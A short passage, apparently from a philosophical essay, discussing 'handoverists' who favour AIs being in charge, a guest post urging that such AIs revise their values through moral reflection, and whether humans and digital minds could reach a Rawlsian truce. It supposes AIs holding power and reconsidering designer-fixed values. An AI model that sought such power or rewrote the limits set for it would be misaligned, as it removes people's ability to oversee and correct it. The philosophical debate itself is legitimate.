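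A fixed goal would also worry some handoverists. In a guest post for Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog opposes locking in our current values and wants the AIs in charge to change theirs as they reflect on moral arguments. Such an AI might read Shiller and find him convincing. Designers could let it reconsider everything except the floor, but that would lock in at least one of today's values. They would not need to do this if the AI's reflection led it to think that weak creatures have claims on strong ones.

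Rawls thought a truce could slowly become a consensus, as people who had first put up with toleration came to value it and raised their children to do the same. Catholics and Protestants had generations in which neither could easily destroy the other, but humans and digital minds may not be evenly matched for nearly that long.
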